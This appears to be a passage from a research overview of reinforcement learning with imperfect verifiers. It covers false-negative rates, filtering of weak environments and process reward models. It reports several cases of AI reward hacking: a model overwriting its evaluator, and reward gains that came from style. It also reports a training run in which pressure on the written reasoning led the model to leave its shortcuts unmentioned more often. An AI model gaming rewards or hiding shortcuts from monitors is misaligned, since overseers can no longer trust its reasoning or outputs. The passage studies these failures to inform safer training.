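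Random false negatives, by contrast, make it take longer to find a first accepted trace but do not change the maximum-likelihood solution. With no false positives, $\tilde p = (1-\rho_-)\,p$, so $\log \tilde p$ and $\log p$ differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. This holds only if every correct trace is equally likely to be rejected.

*Checking the Checkers* offers similar evidence, although it does not test $1/p$ weighting. In code generation experiments, accuracy was 20.8% without errors. With the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates held fixed, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. In a study where the model could overwrite its evaluator, hacking succeeded most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

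It may therefore help to remove questions with weak verifiers or almost no true successes. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined TMax, a collection of synthetic environments for command-line agents, and found that more than 60% had at least one quality problem, such as a weak verifier. The researchers removed these environments, along with any that a stronger model failed twice.

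After filtering left fewer than 30% of the original environments, the average gain from reinforcement learning was 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. The method also penalized repetitive behavior, so the filtering may not explain all of the improvement.

### Checking the reasoning itself

If a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, one could reward the reasoning directly. This works best for formal proofs, where a program checks every step. The program can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

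For ordinary text, the usual tool is a process reward model, which scores individual steps but, like other verifiers, can be exploited by the model being trained. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers trained a model against one such scorer, 43% of the gain in reward vanished once they rephrased the responses, so much of the gain had come from style. Another study used a safer design, applying step scores only when every attempt at a question failed.

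Training on the written reasoning carries a different risk. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026).

During training, the frequency of words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that exploit the reward) fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track actual shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

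In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.
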